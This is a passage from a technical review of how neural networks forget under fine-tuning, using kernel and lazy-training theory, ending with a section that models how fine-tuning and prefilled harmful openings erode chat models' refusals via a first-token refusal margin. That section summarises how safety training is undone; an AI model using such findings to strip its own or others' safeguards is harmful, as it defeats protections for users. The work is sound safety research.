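A model can forget even when the new data come from the same function as the old. In the noise-free lazy regime, Karakida and Akaho show that training on a second dataset of equal size always reduces the error on fresh inputs. Training on a much smaller second dataset increases that error by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the kernel and the size of the second dataset.

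The likely reason is that, after a large first dataset, the remaining error is mostly fine detail that the kernel is slow to learn. An exact fit to a few new points removes the error there, but the kernel spreads each correction to other inputs where it is wrong.

Karakida and Akaho found the same pattern in ordinary training with cross-entropy loss, using a fully connected network on MNIST and a residual network on CIFAR-10. Test error fell steadily from task to task when every task had 500 examples, but not when the first task had 10,000 and the later ones had far fewer. Fine-tuning usually has the same imbalance, so a small dataset might do some damage even if nothing in it contradicts the earlier training.

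Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2026), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, derive a bound that also includes width and training time. They study a network with one hidden layer of m units and a quadratic activation function, which learns K tasks in sequence. The data for each task form four noisy clusters in d dimensions, arranged so that no linear classifier can separate the two classes, and the cluster centres of different tasks are perpendicular. Leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors, later training raises the training loss on task k by at most

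ηT√(K − k) / (d√n) + ηT√(K − k) / (d²(log d)^c) + η²T²K² / √m

where T is the number of gradient steps per task, n is the number of examples in each later task, η is the learning rate and c is a positive constant. If the data had no noise and the network were infinitely wide, perpendicular tasks would not interfere with each other, so each term measures a departure from that ideal:

- The term with n is sampling error. A small dataset overlaps with the old task by accident, and more examples average the accidental part away.
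- The term with the logarithm comes from noise in the old examples, which gives them a small component along the later tasks' cluster centres. Neither a wider network nor more data removes it.
- The term with m is the error of the linear approximation. It grows with the square of the training time and shrinks with width, because a wider network has less curvature.

Making all three terms in the bound negligible requires a width of order d⁸K⁴, which is impractical for all but the smallest problems. An upper bound can be very loose, though, and Taheri and colleagues saw the same trends in much narrower networks. Widening a network from 100 to 10,000 units reduced forgetting, but almost all of the benefit came before 1,000 units. In a sequence of six tasks, doubling the steps per task from 2,000 to 4,000 initially lowered the loss on the first task but left it higher by the end. Enlarging only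 the later datasets reduced forgetting of the first task on the synthetic clusters and on MNIST digits.

In the linearized version of their model, a penalty for moving away from the previous task's weights has the same effect as a smaller learning rate and does not improve these results.

### Varying the amount of feature learning

Graldi and colleagues go beyond the lazy regime with a parameter, γ₀, that controls how much a network's features change. They divide the output by γ₀√N, where N is the width, and multiply the learning rate by γ₀²N to compensate. A small γ₀ makes training lazier by enlarging the output, as Chizat and colleagues described. Training becomes fully lazy as γ₀ approaches zero, while γ₀ = 1 gives strong feature learning at any width. Graldi and colleagues compare this with the standard scaling, in which the divisor does not grow with width and wider networks become lazier.

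Most of their experiments used residual networks up to 4,096 units wide, trained from random weights. The tasks came from Split-CIFAR-10 (five tasks of two classes each), Permuted MNIST (each task shuffles the digits' pixels differently) and Split-TinyImageNet (small photographs in up to 200 classes). They also calculated how a two-layer network trained on 30 MNIST images behaves at infinite width. They measured forgetting as the average relative drop in accuracy, or as the relative change in loss for the two-layer network. They measured feature change by comparing the pattern of similarities among hidden activations on the same images at different times.

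On Split-CIFAR-10, the features changed very little and forgetting was low when γ₀ was below roughly 0.1. Feature change and forgetting both rose sharply above that value. Average accuracy at the end of the sequence was also highest near γ₀ = 0.1, at every width. Smaller values made the network worse at learning each new task, and larger values made it forget more. The infinite-width calculation for the two-layer network showed the same pattern.

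Width reduced forgetting only on the lazy side of the transition. On the feature-learning side, wider residual networks forgot no less, and extra width made forgetting slightly worse in the two-layer network. This helps explain why one earlier group found that wider networks forget less, while another found that the advantage disappears with longer training. When Graldi and colleagues trained networks for longer under the standard scaling, the features changed more, forgetting increased and the benefit of width shrank.

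Graldi and colleagues' measure of forgetting does not fully correct for how much a network had learned. With two classes, guessing gives 50% accuracy, so a network at 60% can lose at most a sixth of its accuracy, while one at 95% can lose almost half. Lazy networks learned the tasks less well and so had less to lose. This difference cannot explain the whole transition, because learning improved rapidly as γ₀ rose towards 0.1, before forgetting increased much. The learning rate also grows with γ₀², and they suggest that forgetting may rise so abruptly because the learning rate becomes too large at high γ₀.

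For a two-layer linear network, they also expand forgetting in powers of γ₀. The constant term is the kernel prediction and the linear term is zero, so the first correction is proportional to γ₀². At γ₀ = 0.1, γ₀² is only 0.01, which fits the flat part of the measured curve. They do not establish the correction's sign in general, so the evidence that feature learning increases forgetting comes from the experiments and the infinite-width calculation.

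When the Permuted MNIST tasks had more pixels in common, the features changed less at every value of γ₀, and the transition to greater forgetting occurred at a higher γ₀. On TinyImageNet, when tasks had many classes (40 in each of five tasks), forgetting first increased with γ₀ and then decreased. At high γ₀, the network learned reusable features during the first task, and those features hardly changed afterwards. Graldi and colleagues call this the pretraining effect, because strong feature learning in the first phase makes the later phases effectively lazy. Increasing the width reduced forgetting in this case too.

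### Transitions in networks with separate output layers

Shan and colleagues found a different kind of transition in networks where two tasks share one hidden layer of N units but each has its own output layer. They assume that learning the second task changes the shared weights as little as possible. The result depends on the load α (training examples per task divided by N) and on a similarity measure γ_sim that runs from −1 to 1.

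- If α is below 1, the second output layer can fit the second task without any change to the shared features, so the network forgets nothing.
- If α is between 1 and a critical value of 1/γ_sim², the shared features have to change, but they change only in directions that do not affect the first task's output. Forgetting is still zero. The network fits its training examples for the second task, but its error on new examples grows without limit.
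- If α is above the critical value, the changes do affect the first task's output. The network partly forgets the first task and generalizes on the second.

For a version of Permuted MNIST with a similarity of 0.56, the theory predicts a critical load of 3.19, and performance changed abruptly at about that value. If the similarity is zero or negative, there is no critical load, and the network fails on new examples of the second task at any load above 1.

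Both groups therefore find that, for a fixed amount of data, widening a network can reduce forgetting by making feature change unnecessary. Their results differ for dissimilar tasks. In Shan and colleagues' model, lower task similarity widens the range in which the network doesn't forget, whereas Graldi and colleagues saw dissimilar tasks cause forgetting at lower values of γ₀. This is probably because Shan and colleagues assumed minimal weight change, while Graldi and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent with no penalty on weight change. When Shan and colleagues relaxed their assumption, their networks also forgot more of the first task and performed better on the second.

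The effect of depth is also inconsistent. In very wide networks with a shared output layer, Shan and colleagues found that adding layers reduced how much the network forgot the first task after learning the second. Graldi and colleagues found that, under the usual scaling, adding layers increased forgetting up to a point, and the deepest networks could no longer learn the tasks. A scaling that keeps the amount of feature learning the same at every depth removed both effects.

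### What carries over to language models

The point about residuals is the easiest to apply to language models, because it follows from the one-step rule and does not depend on images or small networks. The measured transitions are harder to apply, because the networks were tiny by the standards of language models and nearly all of them learned image tasks from random weights using plain gradient descent. Taheri and colleagues saw some of the same trends in small transformers (the architecture behind language models) trained on synthetic clusters, but without pre-training or text. The value γ₀ = 0.1 therefore cannot be used as a threshold for a language model, which has a different scaling, optimizer and starting point.

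A language model also uses the same output layer for all its tasks, so Shan and colleagues' three regimes do not apply to it directly. The Split-CIFAR-10 experiments have a similar limitation because they gave each task its own output layer. Karakida and Akaho point out that, in an infinitely wide lazy network, training one output does not change the others, because the outputs' gradients are perpendicular. The separate layers therefore partly explain the low forgetting on the lazy side. They cannot fully explain it, because Permuted MNIST used one output layer for every task and showed the same transition.

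If feature learning adds to forgetting, a forecast from a fixed kernel will be too low. The infinite-width calculation for the two-layer network shows this most clearly, since γ₀ = 0 gives exactly the kernel prediction and γ₀ = 1 gives more forgetting on the same images. For the finite residual networks, the evidence comes from comparing lazy runs with runs that had strong feature learning. Graldi and colleagues did not compute a kernel forecast for a particular run and check it against the result, although Hidekel and Raviv did so for their small networks.

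An underestimate may not occur for language models, and the pretraining effect suggests one reason it might be small if it does. Pre-training on a very large and varied body of text is more like training on the TinyImageNet tasks with many classes than on a two-class task, so later fine-tuning might reuse existing features and change them little.

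## Whether language model fine-tuning behaves like kernel regression

Pre-training might make later fine-tuning lazy, but experiments on small image networks cannot show whether it does. If fine-tuning a language model is lazy, it should behave like kernel regression, which fits the new examples using only the starting kernel. Malladi and colleagues gave a theoretical argument for this in 2023 and tested it on 14 tasks. They say that a run shows kernel behaviour if it meets both of their conditions for laziness, linearization (the first-order expansion holds) and fixed features (the gradients barely change).

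### Why pre-training could make fine-tuning lazy

Malladi and colleagues mainly studied prompt-based fine-tuning, which turns a classification task into a fill-in-the-blank problem like those used in pre-training. For example, a prompt for classifying a film review adds "It was" and a blank after the review. The model's scores for "great" and "terrible" in the blank serve as its two outputs. Standard fine-tuning instead attaches a new output layer that was not part of pre-training.

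Their theory depends on the output derivative χ, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output and equals the residual with its sign reversed. A task is natural if χ goes to zero on every example as the pre-trained model becomes wider. An infinitely wide model would therefore solve a natural task perfectly before any fine-tuning, given a suitable prompt.

Malladi and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on a natural task meets both conditions for kernel behaviour in the limit of infinite width. The proof also assumes that the outputs stay finite as the width grows and that training can still change them. They illustrate the idea with a three-layer linear network f(x) = vᵀWUx that trains only W and U. One gradient step changes these matrices by ΔW and ΔU, both proportional to χ, and the output changes by

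vᵀ(ΔW)Ux + vᵀW(ΔU)x + vᵀ(ΔW)(ΔU)x

The first two terms are proportional to χ, and their sum is the kernel's prediction. The last term is proportional to χ², so the relative error of the prediction is proportional to χ. In pre-training, χ is not small, and the last term matters no matter how wide the network is. But if the pre-trained model already nearly solves the new task, χ is small and the last term is negligible. The same network can therefore learn features during pre-training and be lazy during fine-tuning.

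A small initial error makes training lazier, as in the criterion of Chizat and colleagues. The theorem therefore does not cover training a model to give answers it now refuses to give, because its initial error on those answers is large.

Checking a limit requires more than one model, so Malladi and colleagues compared the average χ in two sizes of RoBERTa, a language model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. The smaller model is 768 units wide and the larger is 1,024. Across nine tasks, χ was lower in the wider model on four, equal on two and higher on three. It was 0.32 in both models on SST-2, a set of film reviews that gave some of the clearest kernel behaviour in their experiments. The larger model is also deeper, which could also affect χ, but the comparison gives little support to the idea that the natural-task condition explains their results.

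### Kernels for Adam and LoRA

With the sign-based kernel for early Adam training, one step on a training input u changes the output on any other input x by

change in f(x) ≈ −η × sign(χ) × [∇f(x; w₀) · sign(∇f(u; w₀))]

Adam's update rule, unlike the rule for plain gradient descent, does not include the size of the residual χ. An example that the model gets badly wrong moves the weights no further than one that it gets almost right, so a small χ no longer guarantees small steps. The condition for laziness under Adam therefore includes the learning rate, which Malladi and colleagues assume shrinks during fine-tuning in proportion to the largest χ in the dataset. They note that the best learning rates for fine-tuning are in practice lower than those for pre-training.

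The kernel for Adam is also asymmetric, because the sign function is applied to only one of the two gradients. Ordinary kernel regression needs a symmetric kernel, so Malladi and colleagues used a special solver for the asymmetric one. They also tried a symmetric version that takes the signs of both gradients. The two kernels performed similarly on most tasks. On TREC, where the task is to classify questions by type, the asymmetric kernel reached 22.7% accuracy with 16 examples per class, compared with 58.1% for the symmetric one. Malladi and colleagues suspect the solver sometimes hurts the asymmetric kernel, which is the correct one in theory.

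"A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning" argues that the kernel for LoRA is close to that of full fine-tuning. Consider a layer with input x, and let g be the gradient of the model's output with respect to the layer's output. For two examples, full fine-tuning of the layer contributes (g · g′)(x · x′) to the kernel. LoRA instead freezes the layer's weights and adds a trainable product BA to them, where A starts random and B starts at zero. The gradient for A is therefore zero at first, and only B contributes to the kernel, adding (g · g′)(Ax · Ax′). By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, random projection into enough dimensions approximately preserves inner products, so Ax · Ax′ is close to x · x′ when A is suitably scaled.

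The number of dimensions this requires is much larger than the usual rank. For N examples, rank r and an error of size ε, the bound on the probability that some kernel entry in a layer is off by more than ε (in suitable units) is

4N² exp(−(ε² − ε³)r/4)

At rank 8, which Malladi and colleagues used, this bound exceeds 1 for every ε, so it guarantees nothing. Their proof that LoRA fine-tuning is itself lazy assumes a rank proportional to the width. In practice, the two kernels were about equally accurate. With 64 examples per class, both scored 89.2% on SST-2, and they scored 66.5% and 63.5% on RTE, which tests whether one sentence implies another. However, similar accuracy does not show that the individual kernel entries match.

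The calculation also requires B to stay close to zero. Once B moves away from zero, A has a gradient too, which adds (Bᵀg · Bᵀg′)(x · x′) to the kernel. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) uses the same approximation when it writes the change in a layer's weights, up to a scaling factor, as B₀ΔA + ΔBA₀ and leaves out the product ΔBΔA. With B₀ = 0, only ΔBA₀ remains, so changes to A have no effect.

Both *Curvature-Guided LoRA* and *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) assume the kernel regime. The second paper derives its kernels for infinitely wide networks with random weights, then relies on empirical observations that continued fine-tuning stays in that regime, and arguments like this depend on the strength of the underlying measurements.

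### Tests on 14 classification tasks

Malladi and colleagues tested the smaller RoBERTa model, which has 125 million weights, on tasks that included judging sentiment, sorting news by topic, and deciding whether one sentence implies or paraphrases another. For each task they drew five random training sets with 16 examples per class and five with 64. They compared the fine-tuned model with a classifier that used only the starting kernel.

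They counted a task as solved by the kernel if the kernel classifier reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance. By this measure, the kernel solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 of those consistently showed kernel behaviour. On SST-2 with 16 examples per class, plain gradient descent reached 89.0% accuracy and the kernel 88.3%. On TREC the figures were 80.3% and 56.0%. With 64 examples per class, the TREC figures rose to 93.2% and 77.8%, which narrowed the gap.

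The count of 12 is somewhat high. The kernel solves 11 tasks if the 90% rule is applied to average scores under plain gradient descent. It misses the 90% threshold at both sample sizes on TREC, MNLI and SNLI, the last two being larger tests of whether one sentence implies another.

High kernel accuracy is necessary for kernel behaviour but not sufficient. If a run is lazy, a classifier built from the starting kernel should do about as well as the fine-tuned model, so a large shortfall is evidence against laziness. But the kernel classifier is a separate model, and Malladi and colleagues used a validation set to choose how strongly to regularize it and how much weight, if any, to give the pre-trained model's outputs. Its high accuracy shows that the starting gradients contain enough information to solve the task, but the fine-tuned model could still have reached the same accuracy by changing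 its features.

On QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question, the kernel reached 67.3% with 64 examples per class, against 72.8% for plain gradient descent. This meets the 90% rule, but the paper lists QNLI among five tasks that consistently lack kernel behaviour.

### How strict the tests were

To test linearization directly, Malladi and colleagues evaluated the first-order expansion around the pre-trained weights at each fine-tuned model's final weights. A run passed if this linearized model achieved at least half of fine-tuning's improvement over the pre-trained model. The table gives average accuracies for Adam with 64 examples per class, and the share of fine-tuning's gain that the linearized model achieved, calculated from those averages. SST-5 is a five-class sentiment task, and MR is another set of film reviews.

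| Task | Pre-trained | Linearized | Fine-tuned | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 79.0% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 93% |
| MR | 71.9% | 85.0% | 86.0% | 93% |
| SST-5 | 32.6% | 42.9% | 48.5% | 65% |
| QNLI | 51.2% | 60.4% | 74.2% | 40% |
| MNLI | 48.1% | 55.1% | 67.9% | 35% |
| SNLI | 49.8% | 56.9% | 76.9% | 26% |

SST-5 passes on average even though the linearized model misses more than a third of the gain. The rule also has no upper limit, so the linearized model passes even when it outperforms fine-tuning. On MR with 16 examples per class, it reached 84.3%, while fine-tuning with Adam reached 81.3%, so the two models must have disagreed on at least 3% of the reviews. On MNLI and SNLI with 16 examples per class, the linearized model failed by doing worse than the pre-trained model, while fine-tuning improved accuracy by 9 and 15 points.

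This test also uses the final weights from the actual run, so it shows whether the expansion is accurate at those weights, but not whether the starting kernel could have predicted them. A forecast made before training needs both an accurate expansion and a correct prediction of the final weights.

Malladi and colleagues counted features as fixed only if the average relative change in the kernel's entries was less than 2.0. If every entry doubled, the relative change would be 1.0, well below this limit. Unlike the kernel distance of Fort and colleagues, this measure does not distinguish uniform growth from a change in the kernel's pattern. On SST-2 with 64 examples per class, the average change under plain gradient descent was 0.66, so the kernel was not constant even in one of the clearest cases. On TREC it was 2.87 with 16 examples per class and 9.63 with 64.

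They chose these thresholds by hand to make the results easier to present, and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers. Those numbers are good evidence that a fixed kernel approximates the accuracy of fine-tuning on several sentiment tasks. They are weaker evidence about forgetting, because all the test inputs came from the task the model was learning. A kernel could predict the outputs on film reviews well and still be wrong about how training on them changes the model's answers to unrelated questions.

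### Making fine-tuning lazier with a penalty

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, try to make fine-tuning lazy by design. They add a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights, so that training minimizes

(loss on the new data) + (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖²

Bennani and colleagues used the same kind of penalty in their regression formula. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues apply it to the real network, to keep the weights in a region where the linear approximation is accurate. In their experiments they apply it selectively, pulling weights back towards their starting values only where doing so would also reduce the training loss.

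Their bounds assume squared loss and gradient descent with very small steps. Let L be the largest size of the gradient near the starting weights, M the fastest rate at which the gradient changes there, and r the length of the residual over all training examples. After training for time t with a constant penalty,

‖w − w₀‖ ≤ 2Lr(1 − e^(−λt))/λ

Without a penalty, this limit becomes 2Lrt and grows for as long as training continues. With one, the distance never exceeds 2Lr/λ, so a large enough λ keeps the weights within any chosen radius. The gap between the outputs of the penalized network and those of the linearized model is then at most

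2L²r(4Mr/λ + 1)(t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ)

Increasing λ reduces the curvature term 4Mr/λ but not the 1 beside it. The 1 appears because the proof compares the penalized network with a linearized model trained without a penalty. When λ is very large, the network hardly moves while the linearized model keeps learning, so their outputs separate regardless of curvature. The bound also grows with time, so it guarantees little about long training runs.

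Rahimi Afzal and colleagues stress that their analysis covers only fine-tuning with the penalty. But letting λ go to zero in their formula gives a bound for ordinary fine-tuning, 4L²Mr²t², which holds while the weights stay in the region where L and M apply. The bound grows with the square of both the residual and the training time. For short runs, adding the penalty loosens it by about λL²rt². The theory therefore gives some guarantee that ordinary fine-tuning stays lazy when the run is short, the model already predicts the new data well and the curvature is low.

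The experiments trained the smaller RoBERTa model with LoRA at rank 8, using cross-entropy and a version of Adam. On SST-2, with distances and output gaps as Euclidean lengths, the results were:

| Penalty λ | Distance from starting weights | Gap to linearized outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 2.64 | 91.5% |
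| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that stronger penalties bring fine-tuning closer to its linearization. This is true for strong penalties, but weak ones widened the gap on SST-2 compared with no penalty. At λ = 1 the weights moved a fifth as far as they did without a penalty, yet the outputs were further from the linearized model's. This makes distance in weight space a poor guide here to how closely fine-tuning follows its linearization. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the gap fell unevenly from 1.47 without a penalty to 1.06 at λ = 50. The strongest penalty reduced accuracy by about two points on SST-2 and five on CoLA.

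The row for λ = 0 is the most relevant to ordinary fine-tuning. In that run, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the fine-tuned and linearized models, which measures how much their predicted probabilities differ, was 0.54. If this is an average per example, calculated with natural logarithms, it is as large as the divergence when one model is certain of a label and the other gives it a probability of 58%. So an ordinary LoRA run on SST-2, one of the tasks most favourable to the kernel account, can produce probabilities that differ a lot from those of its linearized version.

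Most of the paper's remaining results concern the kernel's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue after adding a small constant to both. Tasks with lower condition numbers tended to have higher accuracy after fine-tuning, including on two small text-generating models, GPT-2 and OPT-125M. This comparison covers only three tasks for GPT-2 and four for OPT-125M. It also does not test laziness, because an easy task might have a well-conditioned kernel even if the model learns new features while training on it.

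### Measurements on generative models

Chat models are much larger than RoBERTa and generate text one token at a time instead of filling in blanks. In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tracked the kernels of four chat models during fine-tuning: Llama3-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B, Hermes3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B. They wanted to use the starting kernel to choose helpful training data, which makes sense only if that kernel stays informative during training. After each epoch, they measured the cosine similarity between the current kernel matrix and the starting one, where 1 means the pattern is unchanged.

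Most kernel similarities were above 0.99. With LoRA on legal questions, Llama's similarity was still 0.9994 after ten epochs. Full fine-tuning changed the kernel more than LoRA did in all four models, most of all in Qwen, where the similarity fell to 0.985 on a financial sentiment task. Similarity occasionally dipped during LoRA runs, and in one run Llama's was 0.959 after the first epoch and 0.999 after the second. These are the most direct measurements of kernel change in models of this size, and at face value they support the lazy account.

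Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on the error that results from using the starting kernel throughout. They correct for uniform growth of the kernel by rescaling time. If the cosine similarity stays at or above 1 − ε, the remaining error in the rate at which the outputs change is at most

√(2ε)/(1 − ε)

times the learning rate, the norm of the starting kernel and the length of the loss gradient. For a similarity of 0.99, this factor is 14%, and for 0.985 it is about 18%. A similarity of 0.99 therefore sounds closer to a fixed kernel than it is. The error can also be larger than the predicted change for outputs that the starting kernel barely affects.

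The cosine similarity between two kernel matrices can stay high even when the part of the kernel that distinguishes one input from another has changed. Suppose every entry of a kernel matrix is 1 plus or minus 0.05. If training replaced the pattern of small deviations with an unrelated one, the cosine similarity would still be about 0.9975. Kernels from a single task may well have a large shared component like this, because all the prompts have the same format. Subtracting the average entry from each matrix before comparing them would give a stricter test.

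Wang and colleagues also approximate the kernel by taking the gradient of the sum of all the model's outputs, which takes far less computation than handling each output separately. If those outputs are the scores of the possible tokens, raising every score equally raises their sum but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The approximation's rank correlation with the standard kernel was above 0.95 on all the models and tasks they tried. This supports using it to rank training examples, as they do, but is weaker support for using it to predict the size of a change in one token's probability.

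Two papers from 2026 measured the error of the first-order expansion. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 100 examples from a test of factual knowledge to compare the actual change in the target token's score after an update with the change predicted from the gradient. The two matched closely for step sizes up to 0.01, with regression slopes near one, but the prediction was inaccurate for very large steps. This is good evidence for the one-step rule in a modern chat model, but it does not show that the rule stays accurate over hundreds of steps, during which the gradients can change.

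*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports small expansion errors on SST-2 and on a reasoning task about coin flips. The errors ranged from about 0.0008 for Llama-2-13B to 0.018 for Llama-3.1-8B, both on SST-2. These results suggest that larger models are not necessarily less linear than RoBERTa. However, the error depends on how far the weights move, so it could be larger with a different dataset or learning rate.

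The theory of forgetting requires the kernel computed before fine-tuning to predict how a model's outputs on unrelated old prompts will drift over a complete run. None of these measurements on generative models tests that prediction. Wang and colleagues measured the kernel on inputs from the new task, and the two studies of expansion error measured how well gradients predict the effect of a given change in the weights. A stable kernel and a small expansion error make an accurate prediction of drift more likely but do not guarantee it.

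### Conditions under which the approximation held or failed

Prompts made a large difference in RoBERTa. Malladi and colleagues replaced the usual SST-2 prompt with a "null prompt" that adds only a blank after the review. With 16 examples per class, the kernel's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 78.3%, while fine-tuning the whole network with plain gradient descent fell only from 89.0% to 88.1%. With no prompt and a new output layer, the kernel reached 62.3% and fine-tuning 79.7%. Fine-tuning lost much less accuracy than the kernel in both cases, which suggests that it changed the features. Malladi and colleagues also attribute several of the failures to poor prompts, such as the TREC prompt, which adds little more than a colon to the question. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

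Whether fine-tuning behaves like kernel regression also depends on the task, though not always in the way the natural-task condition implies. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa did much better than chance on MNLI and SNLI, yet the kernel did poorly on both. On RTE, RoBERTa started near chance, at 53.1%, and the kernel did almost as well as fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues describe the entailment tasks as a deeper mystery. A small initial error may help keep training lazy, but initial accuracy alone does not predict which tasks will show kernel behaviour.

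With a prompt, Adam and plain gradient descent reached accuracies within four points of each other. But on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, and on RTE, most runs with 16 examples per class passed the linearization test under plain gradient descent, while all five failed it under Adam. The improvement from Adam on RTE was under five points, so noise could account for the failures there. For AG News, Malladi and colleagues suggest that the learning rate was responsible. The kernel came within a point of Adam's accuracy, so Adam with a very small learning rate could probably have solved the task lazily. But they had chosen the learning rate that gave the best accuracy, which was larger. Developers usually choose learning rates the same way, so ordinary fine-tuning may be less lazy than the task requires.

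Wang and colleagues found that the learning rate had little effect on the kernel of Llama3-8B-Instruct when training succeeded. After 50 epochs on the financial task, the kernel's cosine similarity to its starting value was 0.9989 at a learning rate of 0.0002 and 0.9983 at 0.002. At 0.02, training diverged. These figures come from a single task, and cosine similarity ignores growth of the kernel, so they do not rule out the learning-rate effect in RoBERTa.

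Theory suggests that fine-tuning behaves more like kernel regression in short runs. *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (2026), which studies models that update their weights on each prompt before answering it, proves that linearized and actual updates stay close for a few steps of moderate size. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that a fine-tuned network with attention layers stays close to its linearization if the network is wide enough and the learning rate is small enough.

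The experiments on RoBERTa only partly fit this. On MNLI, kernel regression trailed plain gradient descent by 6 points with 16 examples per class, 8 with 64, and 11 with 512. On SST-2, it never trailed by more than one point. Malladi and colleagues increased the number of training steps in proportion to the number of examples, so the effects of more data and longer training cannot be separated.

The five-step Llama run by Qi and colleagues was far shorter than any of these, which makes the kernel approximation more likely to hold. But the run used a version of Adam and trained the model on answers it would otherwise have refused to give, and both make it less certain that the approximation holds.

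## What a kernel account predicts about refusals

The kernel predicts changes in a network's numerical outputs, but experiments on safety erosion count refusals. Testing the theory on safety therefore requires an output that the kernel can predict and that largely determines whether the model refuses. The difference between two token scores at the start of the response nearly meets these requirements.

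### The refusal margin

Let x be a harmful request, and pick two possible first tokens for the response. Token a opens a refusal, like the "I" of "I cannot", and token b opens a compliant answer, like "Sure". The refusal margin is the log-probability of a minus that of b:

m(x) = log p(a | x) − log p(b | x) = z_a(x) − z_b(x)

Here z(x) is the list of raw scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax normalization cancels. If a and b were the only possible tokens, a margin of 4 would mean a 98% chance of refusal, and a margin of 0 would mean a 50% chance.

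Suppose the model takes one step of plain gradient descent on a training token y, which follows the context u (a prompt and any response tokens before y). Let p be the model's next-token probabilities at u. Let e_y be a list with 1 at token y and 0 elsewhere, and define e_a and e_b the same way.

- The derivative of the log-probability of y with respect to the scores at u is e_y − p, which is the residual for cross-entropy.
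- The weights therefore move by η J(u)ᵀ(e_y − p), where η is the learning rate and the rows of J(u) are the gradients of the scores at u.
- To first order, this movement changes the scores on x by η J(x)J(u)ᵀ(e_y − p). The product J(x)J(u)ᵀ is the kernel K(x, u).

Subtracting the change in b's score from the change in a's gives

change in m(x) ≈ η (e_a − e_b)ᵀ K(x, u) (e_y − p)

The kernel between two contexts x and u is now a matrix with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the gradient of token i's score at x and the gradient of token j's score at u. A training response with many tokens adds one kernel term per token.

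The formula is easiest to read if the kernel is a positive number k times the identity matrix, so that changing a token's score at u changes only the same token's score on x. Suppose u is another harmful request, the model's probabilities there are 98% for a and 1% for b, and the training answer starts with b. The residual is −0.98 on a and +0.99 on b, so the margin on x falls by 1.97ηk. Once training has made b almost certain at u, the residual is close to zero and further steps on that token hardly change the margin.

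Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, developed a more general decomposition, which covers the log-probabilities of all tokens. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, applies it to the first token of the response and writes it as

change in log p(x) ≈ −η A(x) K(x, u) G(u)

G is the derivative of the training loss with respect to the scores at u. In supervised fine-tuning, it equals p − e_y. A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the same amount from every token's score change, so it drops out of the refusal margin. Other training methods change G but not K. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), extends the analysis to preference training and reinforcement learning.

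Ren and Sutherland used the decomposition to explain some side effects of fine-tuning. For example, a model may answer one question with phrases from the training answer to a different question.

### Why the first tokens matter

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that the start of the response mostly determined whether chat models of the time complied, so a margin between two opening tokens can be a useful measure of safety. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

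Changing only the opening of a response made the models more or less likely to give a harmful answer. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the experimenters started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never gave harmful answers unprompted by such an opening, but the rate rose to 42.1% when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer. The chat and base models also differed most in their predictions for the first few tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

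Fine-tuning undid the safety training in the same place, the first few tokens of the answer. Six steps of training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, in batches of 64, raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The loss, the gradients and the change in the model's predictions were all largest at the first few tokens of the training answers.

Qi, Panda and colleagues then penalized departures from the original model's predictions, strongly on the first five tokens and weakly on the rest. With this penalty, the model gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time after fine-tuning on the harmful examples, compared with 88.9% without a penalty and 86.2% with the weak penalty on every token. This is good evidence that the opening tokens matter causally.

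The margin is still only a partial measure of safety. Qi, Panda and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, which reduced the rate of harmful answers after a five-token harmful opening from 42.1% to 2.8%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that, at positions 20 to 100, suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training. In models like these, the first token can change without the model complying, so one should also measure margins later in the response. In models that write out their reasoning before they answer, the relevant position is the start of the answer.

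### How a steady drift can look like a collapse

Suppose a set of harmful requests has margins spread evenly between 4 and 5, and each training step lowers every margin by 0.05. The model always outputs its most likely token, and a and b are the only serious candidates. At step 80 the margins lie between 0 and 1, and the model still refuses every request. At step 90 it refuses half of them, and at step 100 it refuses none. The margins fell linearly, so a sudden collapse in the refusal rate does not refute a linear account.

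If the model samples its tokens at random instead, the decline is more gradual. The chance of refusing a request with a margin of 4 falls from 98% at the start to 88% at step 40 and 50% at step 80. The shape of a refusal curve therefore depends on both the decoding method and the change in the weights.

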